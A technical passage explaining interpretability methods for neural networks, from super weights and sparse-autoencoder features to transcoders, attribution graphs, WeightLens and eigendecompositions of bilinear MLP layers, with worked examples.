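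A super weight is easier to explain than most weights in a dense model, in that researchers can say what triggers it, where it writes and roughly what happens without it. The "import" weight has a much clearer description, even though removing it would hardly affect its model, so importance and readability are evidently separate properties.

A super weight's output is also nearly the same for every text. This output works much like a constant that the designers could have built in, which is why Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters. A super weight does not link two features, either. The one in Llama-7B connects something like "this is the first token" to a coordinate with no meaning of its own.

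Chance during training seems to determine which coordinates have massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. Every copy had such coordinates, but no two copies shared any of their top three, which were 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

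Whether a single weight plays this role depends on the coordinates. A random rotation of Llama-7B's residual stream, which need not change the model's behaviour, would spread the super weight's contribution over all 4,096 entries in its column, each typically about 1/64 of the original size. Removing any one of them would probably have little effect. Yu and colleagues mention compression methods that rotate activations to remove outliers. Neuron 7003 would still write the same direction after the rotation, which makes its whole output column a more natural unit than one entry in it. The published list for Phi-3-mini also supports this view, since its six super weights belong to two neurons, each writing to the same three coordinates.

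Llama-7B has one such weight, called a super weight, among about seven billion. Yu and colleagues could find it because it produces a spike in the model's activations on any prompt, and they could describe it because its effect is much the same every time. Ordinary weights produce no spike and their effects depend on the text, so the same method does not help interpret them.

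## Reading weights between dictionary features

Researchers mostly learn the units from a language model's activations, because they have no formula for text that would supply the right ones. They train a sparse dictionary, label its directions, and then work out how strongly one labelled direction affects another. If this works, both ends of every connection have a known meaning, unlike the ends of a single weight in a dense model.

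### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one wide hidden layer. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model under study and tries to rebuild it from a few learned directions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ determines which activations turn feature $i$ on, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes

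$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The second term keeps most features at zero on any given input. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features closely. A member of the team scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, where scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

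*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extracted dictionaries of up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so its nominal size is misleading.

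A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. Features before an MLP layer affect features after it through the layer's nonlinearity, so the strength of a connection depends on the input. Transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this problem by replacing the layer. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its features replace the neurons. Only the residual stream, attention heads and normalization lie between one transcoder's decoder and a later one's encoder.

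A model often repeats a step over several layers, and ordinary transcoders then learn a near-copy of the same feature in each layer. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, lets a feature write to its own layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

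JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with this design and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

### The weight between two features

If feature $s$ writes to the residual stream and feature $t$ reads from it later, the virtual weight between them is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector and the earlier feature's decoder vector:

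$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot d_s$$

For a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of the decoder vectors that the feature writes to the layers before $t$. If the path crosses an attention head, the head's output-value matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ goes in between:

$$V_{st}^{\text{head}} = e_t^T\,W_{OV}\,d_s$$

On a given text, the contribution of $s$ to $t$ is the weight times the activation of $s$. For a path through a head, the product also includes the share of attention the head gives to the earlier token.

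Here is an invented case with a three-dimensional residual stream. The downstream feature promotes tokens that begin with D, and it becomes active when its total input exceeds 3. Its encoder vector is $e_t = (0, 1, 0.5)$. One head copies 0.8 of the first coordinate into the second and ignores the rest. There are three upstream features:

| Upstream feature | Decoder vector | Direct weight | Weight through the head |
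|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an acronym | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 |
| The word "Digital" | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Recipes | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose the model is partway through writing an acronym, and the acronym feature is active at 4 on the current token. It contributes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The "Digital" feature is active at 5 on an earlier token that receives half the head's attention, so it contributes $5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 2$. The total of 4 activates the downstream feature, although neither contribution would be enough alone. In a recipe, the recipe feature might be active at 2 and contribute 2, which is below the threshold, so the downstream feature stays inactive.

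The recipe feature nevertheless has the largest weight in the table. The network could have learned an encoder vector that avoids this overlap if there were only three upstream features, but it cannot avoid every such overlap when there are far more features than dimensions.

### Interference in a trained language model

The one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues gives a fairly clean view of this problem, because its features affect the output almost linearly. For each feature they computed a logit weight for every token in the vocabulary:

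$$W_U\,N\,W_{\text{down}}\,d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{down}}$ is the MLP's output matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding and $N$ approximates the final normalization. Each of these weights connects a feature to a token, so only the feature's label can be mistaken. The autoencoder's training also did not use $W_{\text{down}}$ or $W_U$, so when a feature that responds to Hebrew text also promotes Hebrew characters, that is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

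In the histogram of the Hebrew feature's logit weights, nearly all tokens form a broad hump around zero, while Hebrew characters and the fragments that encode them form a small group far to the right. A threshold would separate the two quite well. The feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, also has a second group, but it overlaps with the hump. Olah and colleagues later set out to reproduce this overlap in a toy network.

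The token "fr" can occur in a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to promote it only a little. Tokens with other uses could explain some of the middling weights in the base64 plot, and therefore some of the overlap. This makes the plot weaker evidence that real and interference weights are the same size.

Comparing two models gives better evidence of interference. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random seed, learned a separate dictionary for it, and matched features by when they were active. Both dictionaries had a feature for Arabic script. The two features' activations correlated at 0.91, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23. Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, while the weights of the remaining tokens showed almost no relationship between the two models.

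Both features in the most extreme pair respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token with a high weight in both models.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's effect on a token may not matter if other parts of the model have already made that token implausible. As a rough check, they multiplied each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next. The scores agreed between the two models about as well as the activations did, so most of the disagreement concerned tokens that did not occur. This disagreement would be harmless for explaining behaviour on ordinary text, but not necessarily for predicting behaviour on unusual text.

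### Why attribution graphs cover one prompt

A cross-layer transcoder for a large model has millions of features, and nearly all pairs have some nonzero virtual weight. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied most, only about a hundred features are active per token. An inactive feature contributes nothing, whatever its weights are, so considering one prompt at a time removes most of the interference. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for developing attribution graphs.

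To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization factors, and hold these fixed. They add an error term wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP's output. This makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

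One prompt asks the model to finish the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already written. The graph has three main paths, each running from one of the remaining words to features for its first letter, and then to the output "DAG". Reversing the sign of a word's features reduced the features for its first letter, as the graph predicted.

Attention makes it hard to use the same edges for other prompts. The graph includes what a head moved between tokens but not why it attended to the token it did. If "Aunt Sally" appears once in a text and "Aunt" comes up again, the graph for the next word leads back to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns through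 interactions between features and adding the results to the graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the direct virtual weights without choosing a prompt. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no apparent connection to games. They then ranked the weights by target-weighted attribution, which multiplies a weight by a statistic of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Many more of the top connections made sense, and the sensible ones from the first list, such as the connection to a feature for Ultimate frisbee, remained. Target-weighted attribution is one of the measures that take little compute and were later tried on toy networks.

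But some weights that were almost zero also ranked near the top because their features were so often active together. The ranking therefore reflects correlations in the text as well as what the weights do. It also tends to miss inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress features for being unable to answer. When the suppression works, the two groups are not active together, so a filter based on joint activity discards the weights that cause it.

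Restricting the subject matter worked better. Ameisen and colleagues gave the models all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. Because these are all the possible problems in that range, a plot of a feature's activity over both numbers fully describes its behavior on this task. Most of the virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret. For instance, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, feed into features for answers that end in 5.

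Even here, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text. They thought the "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5, because such answers followed it in the examples. They needed the full plot to correct that label. Nobody can list every relevant input for features about refusal or deception, so errors of this kind are presumably more common there and harder to notice.

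### Keeping only the outliers

Perhaps the strongest virtual weights are reliable enough to use without statistics about text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested this idea on transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, three fairly small language models. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a weight reflects a real connection only if it is much larger than the others of its kind. They work through the layers in order, doing the following for each feature:

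1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix, which gives every token a score, and keep tokens that score at least 4 standard deviations above the mean (4.5 for Gemma and Llama).
2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep those at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, and inherit the tokens already assigned to those features.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself and discard it if the feature stays inactive.

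The surviving tokens are the feature's description, to which one can add the tokens that its decoder vector promotes at the output.

Even if the virtual weights were pure noise with a normal distribution, around 22 from each earlier layer would pass the threshold of 3, because the Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. Much of the filtering therefore happens in the last step, which uses the model's activations but doesn't need a collection of text.

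This procedure gave validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. On about 250 features per layer, a language model rated these descriptions at least as good overall as descriptions written from the texts that activate a feature most. Test sentences based on the procedure's descriptions activated the feature more reliably. However, the descriptions scored lower on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only for what the description covers, so a description can be correct about a token and still miss much of what the feature responds to.

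The pass rate fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context. WeightLens excludes these features by design, since it requires a feature to respond to a token in isolation. For them, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a companion method that traces contributions through attention heads on sampled text. So they can describe part of each model from its weights, but need sampled text for the rest.

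Raw weights can be badly misleading. For example, one Gemma feature in layer 20 responds to forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and come from the ends of names (Phnom Penh, de Gaulle, Kaiser Permanente). None of these tokens activates the feature when run through the model, so the validation step removes them.

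WeightLens recovers the right description through a layer 18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". This feature has an extremely strong virtual weight to the layer 20 feature. An attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" confirms the connection, with a contribution of 8.03. The graph also shows a contribution of 8.91 from the embedding of "all", which does not stand out in the direct projection, possibly because the projection leaves out attention and normalization.

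Validation can also discard good candidates. A feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots with the matplotlib library, and also to the word "receptor", which passes validation because it activates the feature on its own. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" has a strong weight to the layer 3 feature, but WeightLens drops those words because they do not activate it alone. The resulting description is true but leaves out the plotting code, which a reader would most want to know about.

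### Whether these are the right units

All of these readings depend on the dictionary, and no dictionary captures everything. In the one-layer transformer, replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit to the loss, and using 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The errors are larger in larger models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. In the 18-layer model, replacing every MLP with the best transcoder left the top prediction unchanged on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones.

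Whatever the dictionary misses has no encoder or decoder vector, so it has no virtual weights to read. In an attribution graph, it appears as an error that contributes to later features but is itself unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost everything on the scrambled words was error, and they could not trace the source of the refusal.

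Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they also split features. For the one-layer transformer, the 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, the 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues explained all three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary. One responds more to letters and another to digits. This difference matters because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) merges neighbouring digits, so a digit token is not followed by another. The third responds to base64 strings that encode readable text.

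These distinctions are real, and Bricken and colleagues see the smaller dictionary as a useful summary of the larger one. They suspect that choosing the correct number of features matters less than it first appears. But splitting quickly increases the number of weights to read. If two connected features each split into ten, one virtual weight becomes a hundred.

Dictionary features may also be too narrow for the question. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have narrower features for this word. The researchers group related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information. A broader feature can also exclude the cases that a narrow one covers, so that it represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles".

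*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests whether any dictionary gives a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. One experiment inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improve the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, while others can replace features in the smaller dictionary that behave similarly. Another experiment trains a sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of an existing one. It finds that features from large dictionaries often decompose into combinations of features from smaller ones, so they are not basic units either. Leask recommends choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task or looking for basic units with a different method.

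This argument is about size, but the random seed also matters, as in the example from Braun and colleagues. The best evidence on the other side comes from a comparison of two transformers. The median feature in one had a counterpart in the other with an activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. That seems too high for the features to be arbitrary, but half of them had a weaker match. Since both the transformers and their dictionaries differed, we can't tell which caused the weaker matches.

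Several descriptions of the same model may all be useful, as maps at different scales are. Addition may be an example. Cross-layer transcoders produce features for pairs of digits and approximate sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found periodic components like those in the small network that adds on a circle. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as largely compatible and say that their own may not be the simplest. But any claim that two concepts are not connected depends on the dictionary, since a different one might divide the concepts differently.

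A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output well while computing it differently from the MLP. The cross-layer design makes this more likely because it adds connections that the original model lacks. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained one layer at a time show features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer. This simpler account is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model does reinforce these features step by step.

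Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on interventions. For 36 + 59, reversing the features for the final digit 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, though by the same logic it should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Tests of the whole replacement are less encouraging. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After that, the differences compounded from layer to layer, and larger dictionaries made this worse. The error terms make the two models agree on the original prompt, but they do not make them respond alike to a change.

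Transcoders have a more basic limitation for reading the original weights. The formula for the virtual weight between two transcoder features contains their encoder and decoder vectors and, where the path crosses an attention head, the head's own $W_{OV}$, but not the weights of the MLP layers. The transcoder learned to imitate those layers from examples of their inputs and outputs, so a correct reading of its weights explains how the transcoder computes its output but doesn't show that the MLP computes its output in the same way.

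## Bilinear layers and the eigenvectors of their weights

Unlike a transcoder, a decomposition from linear algebra works on the model's own matrices, needs no training and reproduces the weights exactly. The simplest method is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i\, b_i^T$$

The $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the $a_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Piece $i$ takes the input's component along $b_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $a_i$. The sum of the $k$ pieces with the largest singular values is the best rank-$k$ approximation to $W$. Rotating the residual stream rotates the $a_i$ and $b_i$ with it and leaves the singular values unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of coordinates no longer matters.

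*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) cites work from 2022 that often found interpretable directions among the singular vectors of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices. That work used the unembedding to list the tokens closest to each vector. One late attention head had a direction with words for fire at one end and ice at the other. GPT-3, used as a labeller, identified a common theme in the token lists for roughly 70 to 80% of the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices, though it sometimes produced themes for meaningless lists. Removing a direction made its words less likely but rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

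*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* claims that MLP matrices split naturally into perpendicular, interpretable rank-one subspaces. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to look for separate computations inside a single head or MLP. Looking only at the largest singular values may miss some of what a model has learned, since *Small Singular Values Matter* compares trained matrices with random ones and finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

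The method cannot separate features in superposition, because a matrix never has more singular directions than dimensions, and those directions are all perpendicular. The pentagon network's matrix, for example, has only two singular values, both $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, so five features have to share two directions. One valid choice for the first direction is $(0.63, 0.20, -0.51, -0.51, 0.20)$, which mixes all five features. Because the singular values are equal, any other perpendicular pair in the same plane is just as valid. Singular values are rarely equal in practice, but when two are close, a small change to the matrix can mix their directions.

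### Removing the nonlinearity

SVD can decompose the matrices before and after an MLP's nonlinearity, but not the whole layer. For example, if a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 has no effect when $x_2$ is 0, but adds 0.5 to the output when $x_2$ is 1. So no single number describes the effect of $x_1$, and in a layer with many inputs, the effect of each can depend on all the others. The neurons are also a privileged basis, so the layer can't be rewritten in terms of combinations of them.

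A bilinear layer is the gated MLP found in Llama-7B and many other language models, but without SiLU:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad y = P\,g(x)$$

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) develop a proposal that their co-author Lee Sharkey made in 2023. A bilinear layer is nonlinear because it multiplies inputs together, but each pair of inputs has a fixed weight.

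To see this, choose any direction $u$ in the output. Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the rows of $W$ and $V$ for neuron $a$, and let $c_a = (P^T u)_a$ be how strongly that neuron writes along $u$. Then

$$u \cdot y = \sum_a c_a\,(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^T M x, \qquad M = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^T$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ multiplies $x_i x_j$ and the entry $M_{ji}$ multiplies $x_j x_i$, which is the same product. Only their sum matters, so we can replace both with their average. This gives a symmetric matrix with the same output:

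$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^T), \qquad x^T Q x = x^T M x$$

Every real symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. If $q_i$ are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ are the factors by which $Q$ stretches them (the eigenvalues), then

$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i q_i^T, \qquad u \cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

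The output along $u$ is therefore a weighted sum of squares, with no interaction between eigenvectors. Each output coordinate has its own $Q$, and together these matrices form a three-dimensional array called the bilinear tensor. We can include biases by appending a constant 1 to the input.

Some neurons in ordinary models behave almost like this. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons behind the massive activations compute roughly the square of the input's component along one direction, so each has a single eigenvector. The boundary detector in InceptionV1, whose weights appeared to cancel, would be easier to read in bilinear form. A bilinear layer could compare the fine detail on the left and right by computing $(l-r)^2$. The matrix $Q$ for this function has ones on the diagonal and $-1$ elsewhere, so the roles of $l$ and $r$ remain visible.

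The tensor is also unique, unlike the features in a sparse dictionary. Many choices of $W$, $V$ and $P$ compute the same function, but Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers do so exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal.

### The product of two inputs

Take a layer with one neuron that multiplies its two inputs, so that $w = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and the output is $x_1 x_2$. Then

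$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - \tfrac14 = 0$, so they are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Multiplying $Q$ by $(1, 1)$ gives half of $(1, 1)$, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives minus half of $(1, -1)$. At length 1, these eigenvectors give

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

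For inputs of 3 and 2, this is $6.25 - 0.25 = 6$, which is their product. The decomposition is exact, but each eigenvector mixes the two inputs. If $x_1$ meant "the story is sad" and $x_2$ meant "the last word was 'not'", both eigenvectors would respond to both features. The stored weights are easier to read than the eigenvectors here, but only because this neuron happens to keep its inputs separate. Two neurons that square the sum and the difference would compute the same function.

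Each eigenvector is also misleading on its own. Without the second one, the output is $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$, which is 0.25 when only one input is active, even though the product of the inputs is zero.

Adding a second, unrelated product makes the eigenvectors even harder to interpret. For $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, the eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ occurs twice, with eigenvectors along $x_1+x_2$ and $x_3+x_4$. Any other perpendicular pair in the plane they span is equally valid, including $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4$ and $x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4$, which don't show which inputs are multiplied together. Someone who already knew the four input features would learn more from the entries of $Q$, since the only nonzero ones connect $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$.

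The limit on the number of directions is less severe than for SVD. The eigenvectors for one output direction are perpendicular, but those for different output directions can overlap, so a layer can have more eigenvectors than dimensions.

### Reading and attacking image classifiers

The first experiments used small image classifiers, where $u$ is easy to choose because each class has its own output direction. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing. Each network had one bilinear layer between a linear embedding and a linear classification head. They computed $Q$ for each class and used the embedding weights to turn its eigenvectors into images.

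Only a few of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part of the digit. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to evidence against a 5, such as a curve where the top stroke should be. In the clothing classifier, the top eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

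In their earlier experiments, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a digit classifier with 300 dimensions, and it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The most important eigenvectors were also similar across training runs. In the later experiments, the top eigenvectors of two networks of the same size had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

But an important eigenvector may not have a single meaning. Its contribution is a square, so it responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. The second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 detects strokes with two different slopes this way. The first positive eigenvector responds most strongly to images of the digit 4, and the model apparently gets those images right only because a negative eigenvector cancels the response. As in the $x_1x_2$ example, a reader has to consider the eigenvectors together.

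One experiment tested the method on a problem whose answer was already known. Stephen Casper had published a puzzle in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles a particular 1 or the photographic negative of that 1. Others had worked out the rule using the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. It had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was a picture of that 1. The method clearly succeeded, but the task suited it unusually well, because a squared dot product has the same value for an image and its negative.

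Overfitting shows up in the eigenvectors too. Without regularization, they had large values at pixels near the edge of the image, which are rarely part of a digit. Adding random noise during training removed most of these large values and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the earlier experiments, noise between the layers also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. The effect on the eigenvalues is less clear, because the main text of the later paper reports that noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but its appendix reports the opposite.

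Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build adversarial patterns without running the network. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image could make the network classify it as a 3, but would also activate overlapping eigenvectors. They therefore calculated a pattern whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a set. The pattern does not look like a 3. Adding it to images reduced accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and increased the number of images classified as 3. For a network trained without regularization, they made a pattern that used only the outer pixels, which are active in fewer than 1% of images.

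The attack matters more than the pictures of strokes because it uses the weights to predict failures on untested inputs. But the classifier is tiny, and the attack covers only one layer. In a deeper network, each eigenvector can serve as the output direction $u$ for the layer below, so the number of paths multiplies at every layer. Two layers with 300 dimensions give up to 90,000 paths for each digit, and six layers with 512 dimensions would give about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$. Pearce and colleagues do not expect this approach to scale to large models.

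### A circuit that flips sentiment

Reading a language model in the same way requires a choice of $u$, and the unembedding can supply it only in a very shallow model. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg studied a one-layer transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Using only its weights, they looked for pairs of earlier tokens that predict a quotation mark. Of the 100 strongest interactions through one attention head, 99 consisted of a verb such as "say" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon.

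They also decomposed the direction that favours "swim" over other verbs. One eigenvector responds to aquatic animals as subjects, and another, which has a negative eigenvalue, responds to rain, puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector is somewhat polysemantic, because it responds both to phrases that a verb could follow, such as "love to", and to putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

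In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues take $u$ from a sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's output, and use a second autoencoder, trained on the layer's input, to label the inputs. Their main example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, also trained on simple stories. In one layer, two output features respond to words like "not" and "never". One promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". Their decoder vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

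The feature that promotes positive words depends mainly on interactions between two groups of input features. One group promotes negative words and the other responds to negation. Neither has much effect alone, but together they activate the output feature. In a gloomy story, for example, the next word is likely to be negative, and after "not" it is more likely to be "good". (The paper's text describes the first group as negative in one paragraph and positive in another, but only "negative" fits the rest of the account.)

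The two eigenvalues of this feature's $Q$ that are largest in magnitude are 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, like the eigenvalues for $x_1x_2$. If sentiment and negation were two perpendicular directions of length 1, eigenvalues of 0.64 and −0.64 would mean that the layer computes about 1.3 times their product, and the eigenvectors would be the sum and difference of the two directions. Pearce and colleagues recognized sentiment and negation by projecting labelled features onto the eigenvectors. Without those features, the eigenvectors would have been much harder to interpret.

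The two eigenvectors approximate the feature's activation reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature is active. Even when the feature is active, they leave more than 40% of the variance unexplained. Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked this circuit, and their evidence for it is correlation, not an experiment that removes the eigenvectors and checks whether the model stops flipping sentiment.

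A broader test included two transformers trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most output features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's activation when the feature was active.

These figures depend heavily on the dictionary, however. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the last. The reconstruction error, a standard measure of a dictionary's quality, fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The model's weights stayed the same, so the higher correlation came entirely from better choices of $u$. How simple a bilinear layer appears therefore depends partly on the dictionary's training time.

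The method still improves on transcoders in one respect, because the weights between given input and output features are those of the original layer rather than an imitation. But anything the dictionary misses remains unlabelled. When no output directions are known, Pearce and colleagues propose flattening the bilinear tensor into a matrix and applying SVD. They tried this only on digits, where the most important direction separated those with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5.

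### The cost of leaving out SiLU

A more readable layer is of limited use if it makes models much worse. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters that differed only in their MLP layers. SwiGLU is the gated layer with SiLU, and ReGLU has a ReLU in its place:

| Loss after training | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
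| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but each step took longer, so the difference almost disappears when training time is equal. Better software could change this comparison. Pearce and colleagues also cite Noam Shazeer's larger experiments from 2020, in which bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU.

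They also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Its gate uses the function $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ with $\beta = 1$. When $\beta$ is 0, the sigmoid is always one half, so the gate is linear. They lowered $\beta$ gradually from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million, all on a single graphics card. The final loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% more perplexity) than in a copy that kept the original gate and had the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

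Because the conversion takes so little compute, the method looks applicable to existing models, but Pearce and colleagues did not interpret the converted weights. Even if they had, their interpretation would not necessarily apply to the original TinyLlama, just as an interpretation of a transcoder does not necessarily apply to the layer it approximates. This problem disappears if a developer uses the bilinear version instead of the original.

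### From single layers to whole networks

Few researchers have taken up this approach. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, one of them on bilinear MLPs. The follow-up work goes in two directions.

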